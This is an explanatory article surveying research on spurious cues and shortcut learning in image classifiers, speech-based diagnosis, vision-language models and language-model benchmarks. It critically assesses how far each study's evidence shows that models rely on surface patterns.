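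The early COVID-19 datasets were worse. Researchers often took the positive X-rays from one collection and the negative ones from another, so the source of an image nearly determined the diagnosis. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee found in 2021 that networks trained on such data looked accurate in ordinary tests but relied on features unrelated to the disease and failed on images from new hospitals.

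### A flaw that other systems inherit

Each of these classifiers performed one task, so its shortcut could cause errors only in that task. Many current systems instead use a shared model trained without task labels, an approach called *unsupervised* learning. The shared model turns each image into a list of numbers, and other people train small classifiers on those numbers. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, asked whether a shortcut in the shared model can affect everything built on it.

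They recreated the COVID-19 problem with PubMedCLIP, a model trained to match medical images with their captions. Their data combined X-rays without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health with a smaller online collection of positive and negative cases. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP scored 88.6%, averaged over positive and negative images. This overall score did not show how much the classifier's performance on negative images differed between the two sources. It got every image from the National Institutes of Health right but raised a false alarm on 40% of the negative images from the online collection, or about 10 of 25.

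Kauffmann and colleagues found the cause of the false alarms without records of where the images came from. Their technique takes two images that the model treats as similar and traces the similarity to pairs of regions, one in each image. For pairs of COVID-positive X-rays, the matching regions were written annotations on the scans. Both positive and negative images in the online collection could carry such writing, which would explain the false alarms.

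They then tested three general-purpose image models and a simple system for spotting factory defects, changing the data for each one so that the suspected cue no longer helped.

| Shared model and task | Suspected cue | Original score | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, eight kinds of truck | writing, such as a logo | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| SimCLR, 16 kinds of fish | people in the picture | 82.2% | 78.6% |
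| Barlow Twins, 16 kinds of fish | people in the picture | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Defect detector, five products | very fine image detail | 0.92 | 0.80 |

The last row gives an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. For the trucks, the researchers added a logo to every picture. For the fish, they kept only pictures showing people and rebalanced the classes. The drops in accuracy are moderate. A network trained on the labels in the usual way lost 0.6 points on the trucks and 2 points on the fish.

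The models rely on different cues because they were trained differently. CLIP learned to match pictures with text from the internet, and writing inside a picture helps a lot with that. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learned to match crops of the same photograph. If the photograph shows an angler holding a fish, the model can match the crops using the angler alone and may record little about the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these shortcuts come more from the training method than from the data, so collecting more pictures might not help.

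The defect detector compares each new picture with pictures of undamaged products and reports a defect if the difference is large. The researchers replaced the program that shrinks the pictures with one that improved image quality by smoothing out jagged edges, and the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Part of its defect score had come from fine pixel noise, which the new program removed.

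Both flaws could be repaired in the shared part, and a repair there carries over to every classifier built on the model, just as the flaw did. Deleting the units in an early layer of CLIP that responded most to writing raised accuracy on the trucks with logos from 80.5% to 85.0%. Blurring the factory pictures brought the detector's score back to 0.93.

### Diagnosis from silence

The same problem turned up in voice recordings, which some researchers hope to use to detect illnesses such as Parkinson's disease. One team reached nearly 100% accuracy using only the silent parts of a widely used set of recordings of people with and without Alzheimer's disease. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) then checked five other datasets. They used a program to cut out everything it recognised as speech, and trained the same kind of classifier once on the full recordings and once on what remained.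 They did this with three ways of describing the sound. The table gives F1 scores for one of them, a speech model called wav2vec 2.0.

| Dataset | What the classifier predicts | Full recording | Speech removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | dysarthria, a disorder of speech muscles | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ | depression | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.46 |
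| UCLASS | where the recording was made | 0.85 | 0.89 |

In the first two datasets, removing the speech did not lower the classifier's score, and room noise and microphones are the likely reasons. The UCLASS result supports this, because all its speakers stutter and the classifier predicted only the recording site. Microphones evidently leave traces in recordings that a classifier can detect. In TORGO, the features that mattered most described loudness, which depends on how far a speaker sits from the microphone. After Jouaiti and Ma equalised the loudness, the classifier still scored 0.83 and relied mainly on other features, including one tied to the resonances of the voice. When one suspected cue is removed, a classifier may rely on the intended feature or on another spurious cue.

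These scores are less reliable than they look, though. TORGO has 15 speakers and the researchers held out about a fifth of them, so its scores are based on roughly three people. About three quarters of the DAIC-WOZ participants are not depressed, so a classifier that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66 by this measure. The 0.74 scores from silence and from speech are both only slightly better than that. On MDVR-KCL, by contrast, the classifier did much worse without speech under all three descriptions of the original sound. The audit gives good reason to distrust published scores on some of these datasets, but much less reason to think that illness doesn't affect the voice.

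### Answers about images that nobody supplied

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures, such as what kind of fracture an X-ray shows, and sent them without any pictures to *multimodal* models, which accept images as well as text. The models included versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

All the models confidently described missing images more than 60% of the time on average, instead of pointing out that there was no image. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with textbook details. The researchers call such a description a *mirage*. When they added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90 to 100% of the time. The models noticed missing images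 more often in the ordinary chat interfaces, but this improvement disappeared when the prompt mentioned an attachment.

The invented medical images tended to show disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without attaching any image. Its common answers included urgent conditions such as heart attack and melanoma. The prompt stated that an image was attached, so this part of the study measures how the model handles a false statement. A real user could unknowingly make the same false statement if an upload failed.

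The researchers next ran four models on six established benchmarks, with and without the images, and divided the accuracy without images by the accuracy with them. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy without the images. For example, on MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 61.5% correctly with the images and 43.8% (456 questions) without them. It therefore kept 71% of its accuracy.

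This ratio doesn't correct for guessing. MicroVQA offers up to five options per question, so random guessing would get at least 20% right. Another benchmark consists of yes-or-no questions, where guessing would get half right. But guessing can't account for 43.8%. The questions must contain strong clues, such as a description of the patient's symptoms or wrong options that are easy to rule out. Some questions may also have been in the models' training data, since all six benchmarks are public.

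Asadi and colleagues tested how well a model could answer questions about chest X-rays without seeing the images. They trained a small text-only language model, with 3 billion weights, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark of chest X-ray questions, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the frontier multimodal models tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that described the X-rays, some of which could be mistaken for the reference explanations.

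The comparison is uneven because the small model was trained on this benchmark and the radiologists weren't. The result shows that a high score on ReXVQA doesn't prove a system used the X-rays, but it doesn't show that the larger models ignored them. Pfungst found the same fault in his date questions, which Hans could answer when somebody nearby knew the day.

The researchers also told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. It did worse than before on all three benchmarks they tried, although it had the same information about each question. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it scored lower in 23 subjects, higher in 5 and the same in 2.

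Asadi and colleagues propose that the two prompts trigger different ways of answering. In their account, a model told to guess reasons openly from the question's text and picks the most likely option. When it proceeds as if an image were there, it also uses patterns that it never states, such as regularities in how a particular benchmark is written. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which fits this explanation. But nobody examined the models' internals, and the researchers present the explanation as a hypothesis. The guessing prompt also asked the model to write down its reason, which might have affected accuracy by itself.

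Benchmark builders often remove questions that a model can answer without the image, which they find by telling a model to guess. Whatever the cause of the finding, it means that this check will miss some of those questions. MMMU-Pro already excluded questions that text-only models could solve, but GPT-5.1 still answered 48% of the remaining questions without images.

Asadi and colleagues also produced some of the best evidence that the models do use images. They deleted every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. With the images restored, Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.8% of the remaining MMMU-Pro questions correctly, which it can hardly have done from the text alone. On the remaining MicroVQA questions it scored only 23.2%, about what guessing among five options would give, so it apparently got little from those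 images. All these models date from 2025, so the figures may not hold for their successors.

### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

Removing the image is a crude test of whether a model uses it, because the result also depends on how the model responds without one. In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) replaced the images in 60 Italian medical exam questions with blanks. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 83.2% to 55.3%, while three other models lost between 2.4 and 8.5 points. GPT-4o seems to depend on the image most, but much of its drop came from refusing to answer. A model that read X-rays equally well but guessed more readily would have appeared not to use the images.

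Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, avoided this problem by always showing an X-ray and changing whose it was. They tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. Most of these asked whether a finding, such as fluid around the lungs, was present. For each of those that a system had answered correctly, they kept the question and made two replacements:

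- In the *same-label swap*, the new X-ray comes from another patient for whom the correct answer is the same.
- In the *opposite-label swap*, it comes from another patient for whom the correct answer is the opposite.

A perfect reader of X-rays would keep every answer in the same-label swap and change every answer in the opposite-label swap. Using only the opposite-label swap would not be enough, because a system might change its answer whenever the picture looks different, whatever it shows. The researchers therefore subtract one rate from the other:

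swap score = % of answers changed by the opposite-label swap − % changed by the same-label swap

Qwen3-VL-32B, a general-purpose model, had answered 1,150 of these questions correctly. It changed 25.7% of those answers in the same-label swap and 48.4% in the opposite-label swap, so its swap score is 48.4 − 25.7 = 22.7. A perfect reader would score 100. A system that always says "yes" would score 0 because it never changes an answer, and so would one that tosses a coin, because it changes half its answers in either swap.

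| System | Changed, same label | Changed, opposite label | Swap score | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 17.7% | 59.5% | 41.8 | uses the image |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% | 30.9 | uses the image |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 29.6 | uses the image |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 22.7 | uses the image |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 | unstable |
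| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0 | ignores the image |
| Two text-only models | 0% | 0% | 0 | ignores the image |

(Gemma's score differs slightly from the subtraction because it counts only questions that the model answered after both swaps.)

The text-only models received no image and served as a baseline. LLaVA-Med-7B, a model built for medicine, received the images but said "yes" to every question. Mistral's answers changed about as often when the new X-ray had the same correct answer as when it had the opposite one, so something in the images affected its answers, but the finding did not. The other four systems used the image, but still kept roughly half of their correct answers when the new X-ray called for the opposite answer. Lotfinia and colleagues fixed the rule for sorting systems into the three categories before running the opposite-label swap, and every system landed in the same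 category on a second dataset from another hospital.

Ordinary accuracy would have misranked some of these systems. One text-only model answered 55.3% of all the questions correctly, ahead of Mistral (46.6%) and LLaVA-Med (47.9%). It scored 91.8% on 452 questions where the finding was always present, because it nearly always said "yes". The results were different on the 1,976 questions that cannot be answered without the X-ray, where the researchers averaged the accuracy on "yes" cases and "no" cases so that a constant answer earns 50%. On this measure, Gemma beat the text-only model by 10.4 points on the questions that both had answered.

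A system can use the image without detecting the disease. The replacement X-rays matched the originals only on the finding being tested, and a patient with a collapsed lung may also have a drainage tube in the chest. A system that relied on the tube would score well on the swap test. To test further, Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the region that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. The three multimodal models that used the image changed between 17.5% and 33.5% of their correct answers, more than when a patch of the same size covered another part of the X-ray.

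The remaining answers did not necessarily come from shortcuts, because evidence of disease often extends beyond the marked box, and experts use it. When two radiologists read 100 of the same X-rays with the marked region covered, they changed only 38.4% and 13.3% of their correct answers. The radiologists were still more accurate overall, scoring 86% and 82% on a balanced set of 200 questions, while the eight systems scored between 50% and 73%.

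In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Krishna Murali and colleagues (2026) replaced images with very similar ones that had a different correct answer. Four small open models lost at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks but 48 to 61 points on general ones, so the models can depend on images. The medical losses may be small because the models ignore medical images, or because they read them too poorly to gain much from them. On four medical benchmarks, one of these models scored 56.5% with the right images and 43.5% with blank ones. The right images therefore added only 13 points, which left little accuracy to lose when they were replaced.

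### Do the methods for removing shortcuts work?

To make the model just mentioned more sensitive to images, Zafar and colleagues rewarded it during training for changing its answer when the image changed. Its accuracy rose from 56.5% to 63.3%, although some of the training data overlapped with the test benchmarks. But by one measure, the retrained model was less sensitive to images. When the researchers cut the images into small squares and shuffled them, it gave the same answer as for the intact image in 70% of cases, compared with 52% for the original model.

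Delzer and Bender tested five correction methods in nine settings, made from five kinds of picture, most of them in two versions. They deliberately used little data and very strong cues. One task is to tell whether a person is smiling, and the cue is the opacity of a watermark. Another repeats the hospital problem with microscope images of tissue, where the cue is a colour cast that differs between two hospitals. In the harsher version of this hospital task, the cue agreed with the label in 98% of the training images. The uncorrected network got 99% right on validation data with the same bias, but 55.3% on a test set with equal numbers of every combination of label and hospital.

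The methods intervene in different places:

- *Last-layer retraining* adjusts only the final layer, using a small set of images in which the cue no longer predicts the label.
- *Group DRO* retrains the whole network and gives more weight to whichever combination of label and cue it handles worst.
- *P-ClArC* finds the direction in the network's activations that corresponds to the cue and removes it.
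- *RR-ClArC* finds the same direction and penalises the network for responding to it.
- *Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (CFKD) edits each image until the network changes its answer. A teacher then checks whether the edit changed the intended feature. If it changed only the cue, the edited image joins the training data with its original label.

The table shows the published results averaged over the nine settings. The first column gives the mean accuracy across the four combinations of label and cue, and the second gives the accuracy on the combination where it is lowest.

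| Method | Mean accuracy | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

All five methods helped on average, but none came close to solving the problem. Even the best one averaged under two thirds accuracy on the worst combination, on tasks with only two possible answers. CFKD came first in six of the nine settings, but in one of the two hospital settings it left mean accuracy unchanged and lowered accuracy on the worst combination. It also used information that the other methods did not have, because its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on data without the bias. Bender helped invent CFKD, which is another reason to want an independent comparison.

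Last-layer retraining did poorly here, although earlier researchers had used it to recover the intended features. This is probably because too few images lacked the cue. In eight of the nine settings, the method had only eight images for each combination, and the network had usually memorised them already, so they produced almost no error to learn from. In the ninth, which had 93 images per combination, retraining raised mean accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%.

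Four of the five methods also need labels showing which images contain the cue. The figures in the table assume correct labels, which are rarely available in practice. Delzer and Bender therefore tried to obtain them by clustering heatmaps, the method that had exposed the horse tag. It worked well only on artificial pictures of coloured squares, where the cue was the brightness of the background. On the harsher version of the smiling task, only 20% of the images it assigned to one of the rare combinations belonged there. When the task was to recognise blond hair and the cue was the person's gender, the clusters were useless for separating men from women. Many clusters grouped images by background colour, apparently a second spurious cue that nobody had planted.

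## When did language models appear to understand but follow surface patterns?

Text contains spurious cues too, and they are harder to spot than a copyright tag because the same words carry both the cue and the meaning. In *natural language inference*, for example, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Researchers have several ways to check whether a model relies on spurious cues instead of the sentences' meaning.

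- *Show only part of the input.* The model sees "Nobody is at the beach" without the sentence that came before it, so it cannot know what this contradicts. If it still picks the right label for most such items, the second sentences must give the labels away.
- *Make the cue and the right answer disagree.* "The gardener phoned the plumber" has the same words as "The plumber phoned the gardener", but neither follows from the other. A model that only compares words will say that they do.
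- *Change a detail that should not matter.* "Ines buys 3 bags of 6 apples" needs the same multiplication if Omar buys them, or if the bags are green.

A good score on partial input shows only that a model could have done without the rest, as with the image questions that models answered without images. *CHIMERA* (Chi, Hou and colleagues, 2025) also found that some open models identified items in diagrams about as well without the diagrams as with them. The other two designs give more direct evidence about the model if the altered question is still clear and no harder than the original.

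### Words that gave the answer away

Suchin Gururangan and colleagues reported the best-known partial-input result in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018). They trained a simple classifier on only the second sentence of each pair, and it chose the right label for 67% of one large dataset and 53% of another. Always choosing the most common label would score about 35% on either. Paid workers had written the second sentences to fit given labels, and many had produced a contradiction by adding a word such as "nobody" or "not".

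A year later, *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao, 2019) reported a similar cue behind a more impressive score. Each question in the test gave a claim, a reason for it, and two possible assumptions linking them. In one question, the claim was that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason was that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption was that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one was that all other search engines do. BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, scored 77% in its best run, while people without special training scored about 80%.

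Niven and Kao doubted that BERT had understood the arguments. When they showed it only the two assumptions, with no claim or reason, it still reached 71%. One cue was the word "not". When only one assumption contained it, that assumption was right 61% of the time. Niven and Kao then added a copy of every question with the claim negated, so that the other assumption became the right answer. Each assumption was now right once and wrong once, so its wording no longer helped. After retraining on the balanced questions, BERT's best score was 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This shows that BERT's original 77% had come almost entirely from the wording. It doesn't rule out that a network could learn the task, because BERT had only a couple of thousand examples to learn from.

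McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, applied the conflict design to natural language inference. In 2,419 examples from the standard training data, every word of the second sentence also appeared in the first, and in 2,158 of those (89%), the second sentence followed from the first. They suspected that a model could therefore learn to judge that a sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the first. They used templates to write 30,000 new sentence pairs, called HANS, to test for three versions of this shortcut.

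| Shortcut | First sentence | Second sentence, wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accept anything built from the same words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Accept any unbroken run of words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Accept any complete clause | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

The second sentence follows from the first in half of the pairs, so guessing scores 50%. McCoy and colleagues tested BERT, which had scored 84% on the ordinary test, and three older systems. On HANS, all four were nearly always right when the shortcut gave the right answer, but mostly scored below 10% when it didn't. BERT got every pair wrong in which the subject and object had swapped places, as with the gardener and the plumber. Paid online workers averaged only 76%, but they did equally well on both halves. The models'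 errors were almost all on pairs where the shortcut gave the wrong answer, as expected if they were relying on it.

McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT probably could tell a subject from an object, but that its training examples had never made clear that the difference mattered for this task. Yoav Goldberg had already found BERT good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires that distinction. McCoy and colleagues tested their explanation by adding 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, an increase of about 8%. BERT then did very well on HANS and did no worse on the ordinary test.

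Some of the improvement carried over to kinds of sentence left out of the extra training, but in one case a new shortcut replaced the old one. When the added examples included passive sentences only in pairs where the second sentence did not follow from the first, BERT classified every passive pair as one where the second sentence did not follow, even when it did, as with "The lawyer was advised by the actor" and "The actor advised the lawyer".

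### School mathematics with altered details

The models in those studies were small by current standards, and each was trained for a single task. General chatbots pose a different problem, because their training data may have included the public tests used to evaluate them. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and turned them into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times and tested 25 models. They also made some versions with extra conditions and others with an irrelevant remark.

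| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two conditions added | Irrelevant remark added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

New names and numbers barely changed the stronger models' scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues interpreted the general decline as a sign that models had seen the original questions in training. But a score on 100 questions is uncertain by several points, and Desi Ivanova and colleagues argued that the comparison has to allow for this. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the decline is not statistically significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions. The column with two added conditions is also weak evidence of a shortcut, since longer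 problems give models more chances to make a mistake.

The irrelevant remarks caused drops in accuracy far too large to be noise. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but "five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Another question is about the cost of school supplies at today's prices, with the added remark that prices were 10% lower last year. OpenAI's o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

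Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models match questions to patterns from their training rather than reasoning formally. A shortcut such as "use every number" would explain the errors well, because it works on school math problems, where almost every number is needed, but fails when someone adds an irrelevant one. Even when shown eight worked solutions to the same question without the irrelevant remark, the stronger models in the retest did not return to their earlier scores, though some weaker models improved a lot.

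However, pupils learn the same rule from the same kind of problem, and a person might take the small kiwis as a hint that they shouldn't be counted. The study has no human scores on these questions, so it can't show that people would do much better. The drop in accuracy also shrinks steadily, from 63 points for Phi-3-mini to 15 for o1-preview, which would be odd if language models could only match patterns. The study's best models date from 2024.

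### Cues in sentence structure and names

The order of nouns and verbs can also be a cue. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, found that a model that answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" may give the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has a similar structure but no meaning. They suspected that models learn to associate a sentence pattern with a subject area, here geography, and rely on that association to answer.

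To test this, they planted the cue by training three sizes of OLMo-2, an open model, on about 21,600 statements in which each subject area had its own sentence pattern. The largest model completed 94% of the statements correctly in the pattern it had learned for that subject, but only 40% in a pattern belonging to another subject. Replacing key words with their opposites while keeping the pattern left accuracy at 93%, but replacing them with random words cut it to 13%. So the models had learned the planted cue, but they did not generally ignore nonsense. The Paris example is more extreme than the average result, and a model may also have simply memorised that Paris goes with France.

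The evidence on models that other companies had trained is weaker. Shaib and colleagues gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-4-Maverick and an OLMo-2 model the same tasks in many wordings. They separated the wordings that a model had answered correctly from the rest, then replaced some words in both groups with synonyms. When judging the mood of short messages, GPT-4o scored 69% on the first group and 36% on the second. But a wording that leads a model to a wrong answer will usually still do so after a few synonym changes, whatever the reason, so the gap shows that wording matters but not that sentence structure is responsible. Shaib and colleagues themselves call their results for GPT-4o and Llama speculative, because nobody outside the companies knows whether the models trained on these tasks. They also tested no models that reason at length before answering.

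A model that relies on a spurious cue can be confident in its wrong answers, so its uncertainty may not warn the user. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people whose surnames predicted facts about them, such as where they were born, and trained small models on the data. The stronger the link, the more confidently the models gave wrong answers about people who weren't in the training data, and the less well the standard methods for detecting made-up answers worked. Training the models to say "I don't know" also became less effective.

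Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models real factual questions. The models were more confident, and gave the same answer more consistently, when the things named in the question and answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. This overlap is only a rough proxy for a spurious cue, since true facts also link things that people write about together. Still, a model's confidence is poor evidence that it has avoided a shortcut, because a strong cue can produce the same confidence as knowledge.

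### Causal questions with the causes removed

One way to keep test questions out of the training data is to generate new ones with a program. CLADDER, a program released in 2023, writes yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Each question includes a short story, a description of what influences what, and usually some probabilities. A simple one might give recovery rates of 40% for untreated patients and 70% for treated patients, and ask whether treatment makes recovery more likely. In harder questions, a third factor affects both treatment and recovery, so the solver has to correct for it.

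Recent models do very well on CLADDER, but Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, found that the program that generates its questions leaves cues in every set. For many questions about the effect of a treatment, comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease" is nearly always enough to find the answer. They trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, on features such as the question's length, a few of its numbers and the presence of certain words. It answered 87% of the questions correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 language model from OpenAI, scored 84% when it answered immediately and 94% when it reasoned first.

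Clarke and colleagues then removed parts of the CLADDER questions. Removing the story's background and the statement of what influences what lowered five leading models' accuracy by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Accuracy fell further when they removed probabilities needed for the calculation, but it stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" changed GPT-5.2's answers from always right to almost always wrong. Clarke and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the models saw CLADDER questions in training and learned the patterns of the program that generated them.

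The deletions are weaker evidence for this than they seem. If comparing two numbers usually gives the right answer, a competent person who couldn't see the background would compare them too. And a model that relies on cues when the numbers are missing might not rely on them otherwise.

Their own results also contain strong evidence on the other side. One of the ten question types gives a story with fixed rules and asks what would have happened if something had been different. The random forest scored 49% on these, no better than chance, so the cues it used did not help. GPT-5.5 scored 70% when answering at once and 94% when it reasoned first. Familiarity with CLADDER might account for some of the 70%, but it doesn't readily explain why reasoning added 24 points. Other cues may exist that the random forest could not use.

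On CounterBench, a separate set of causal questions, every OpenAI model that Clarke and colleagues tried scored between 49% and 52%, while the random forest trained on CLADDER reached 79%. They take this as a sign that the models' success does not carry over. But GPT-3.5-turbo, from the first generation of chatbots, did as well as GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning switched on. When models of such different ability all score at chance, the test itself may be the cause, for instance because the prompt asked for one-word answers. Letting the models answer at length would be an easy way to check this.

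Cues in a benchmark can also mislead people who are trying to remove cues. Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, replaced the events in CLADDER questions with random letters before training small models on them, so that the models could not rely on familiar associations between events. They report that these models outperformed both models trained the ordinary way and larger models. The letters remove cues in the events' names but leave the probabilities in the same order, so a model could still have learned to compare the first two.

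### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

To test how often the newest models fail at simple tasks, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, collected 544 questions that most people find easy and gave them to 18 models in November 2026. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. Another is what colour the third letter of each word in a neon sign is. The questions come in groups of four close variants, so we can check whether a model that gets one right also gets the others right.

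The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score on this stricter measure, 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The weakest of the 18 models did far worse.

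Some of the fall from 97% to 86% comes from requiring four correct answers in a row. A model that errs at random on 3% of its tries will get four in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89). Kelly and colleagues also kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong in four tries, so the scores are weak evidence of how often models fail easy questions in general.

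The failures also don't show that a model relied on a spurious cue. The best models solved every group at least once when they had several tries, so they had the ability but used it unreliably. A shortcut normally gives the same wrong answer every time the cue misleads it, as BERT did with swapped subjects and objects. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

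### Puzzles that were too long or had no solution

A test can also make a model look worse than it is. The best-known dispute about this began in June 2025, when Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. Several of them had also worked on GSM-Symbolic. They tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on puzzles whose size they could increase. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, and the models had to list every move.

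The reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium size, but above a certain size their accuracy collapsed to zero. Near that size they also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving the models the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason that carries over to harder problems.

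Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which named the model Claude Opus as a co-author. One decisive objection concerned another of the puzzles, in which pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. No solution exists with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Shojaee and colleagues had included such puzzles and counted every reply to them as wrong, so even a model that correctly said the puzzle was impossible would have failed.

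Lawsen also argued that the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions did not fit into the permitted output, and that models sometimes explained the method and said they would not print every move. At around ten tokens a move, the 32,767 moves for fifteen disks would indeed exceed the limit of 64,000 *tokens*, the pieces of words in which models write. But accuracy had already collapsed by ten disks, which take 1,023 moves and would use less than a fifth of the limit. Lawsen later said that the reply had started as a joke and contained mathematical errors.

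Another objection holds despite those errors. The scoring required a perfect list of moves, so a model that knows the method and gets each move right 99.5% of the time, however tall the stack, would still fail more often as the list gets longer.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 97% |
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

The scores collapse even though the model's accuracy on each move stays the same. This would also explain why supplying the method didn't help, since the hard part is carrying it out a thousand times without a mistake. Most people working by hand would make mistakes too. This explanation doesn't account for why the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles grew, though they may have stopped attempting lists of moves that were too long.

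When Lawsen asked models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they wrote correct ones, so the original scoring had missed something they could do. But programming textbooks have used this puzzle for decades, so the models may have memorised the program.

Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) and found that each side was partly right. When they used only river crossings that have a solution, a reasoning model solved some with more than 100 pairs. The earlier river-crossing failures, which had looked like the clearest sign that models can't reason, therefore came largely from the choice of puzzles. On the Tower of Hanoi, the model still went wrong at about eight disks, even when it could work through the moves in smaller portions, so output limits don't fully explain those failures.

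### What a computer-checked proof shows

Both kinds of error are harder to make with a mathematical proof. A model can get half of all yes-or-no questions right by guessing, but it can't guess a long proof, and a proof that works can't result from a flawed answer key. Kelly and colleagues contrast the mugs and neon letters with two AI-assisted results from 2026: progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude.

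The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The checker accepts a line only if it follows by fixed rules from earlier lines and a short list of accepted axioms, regardless of how persuasive the argument sounds or who wrote it. People still have to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they meant and that nobody has added an extra assumption. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed the result with his own computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

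Such a proof establishes that the theorem is true and rules out some of the explanations that worked for earlier successes. Claude must have done more than repeat its training data to help produce it, because there was no published proof of the theorem to copy, and no cue in the wording of a question could have supplied millions of lines of valid argument.

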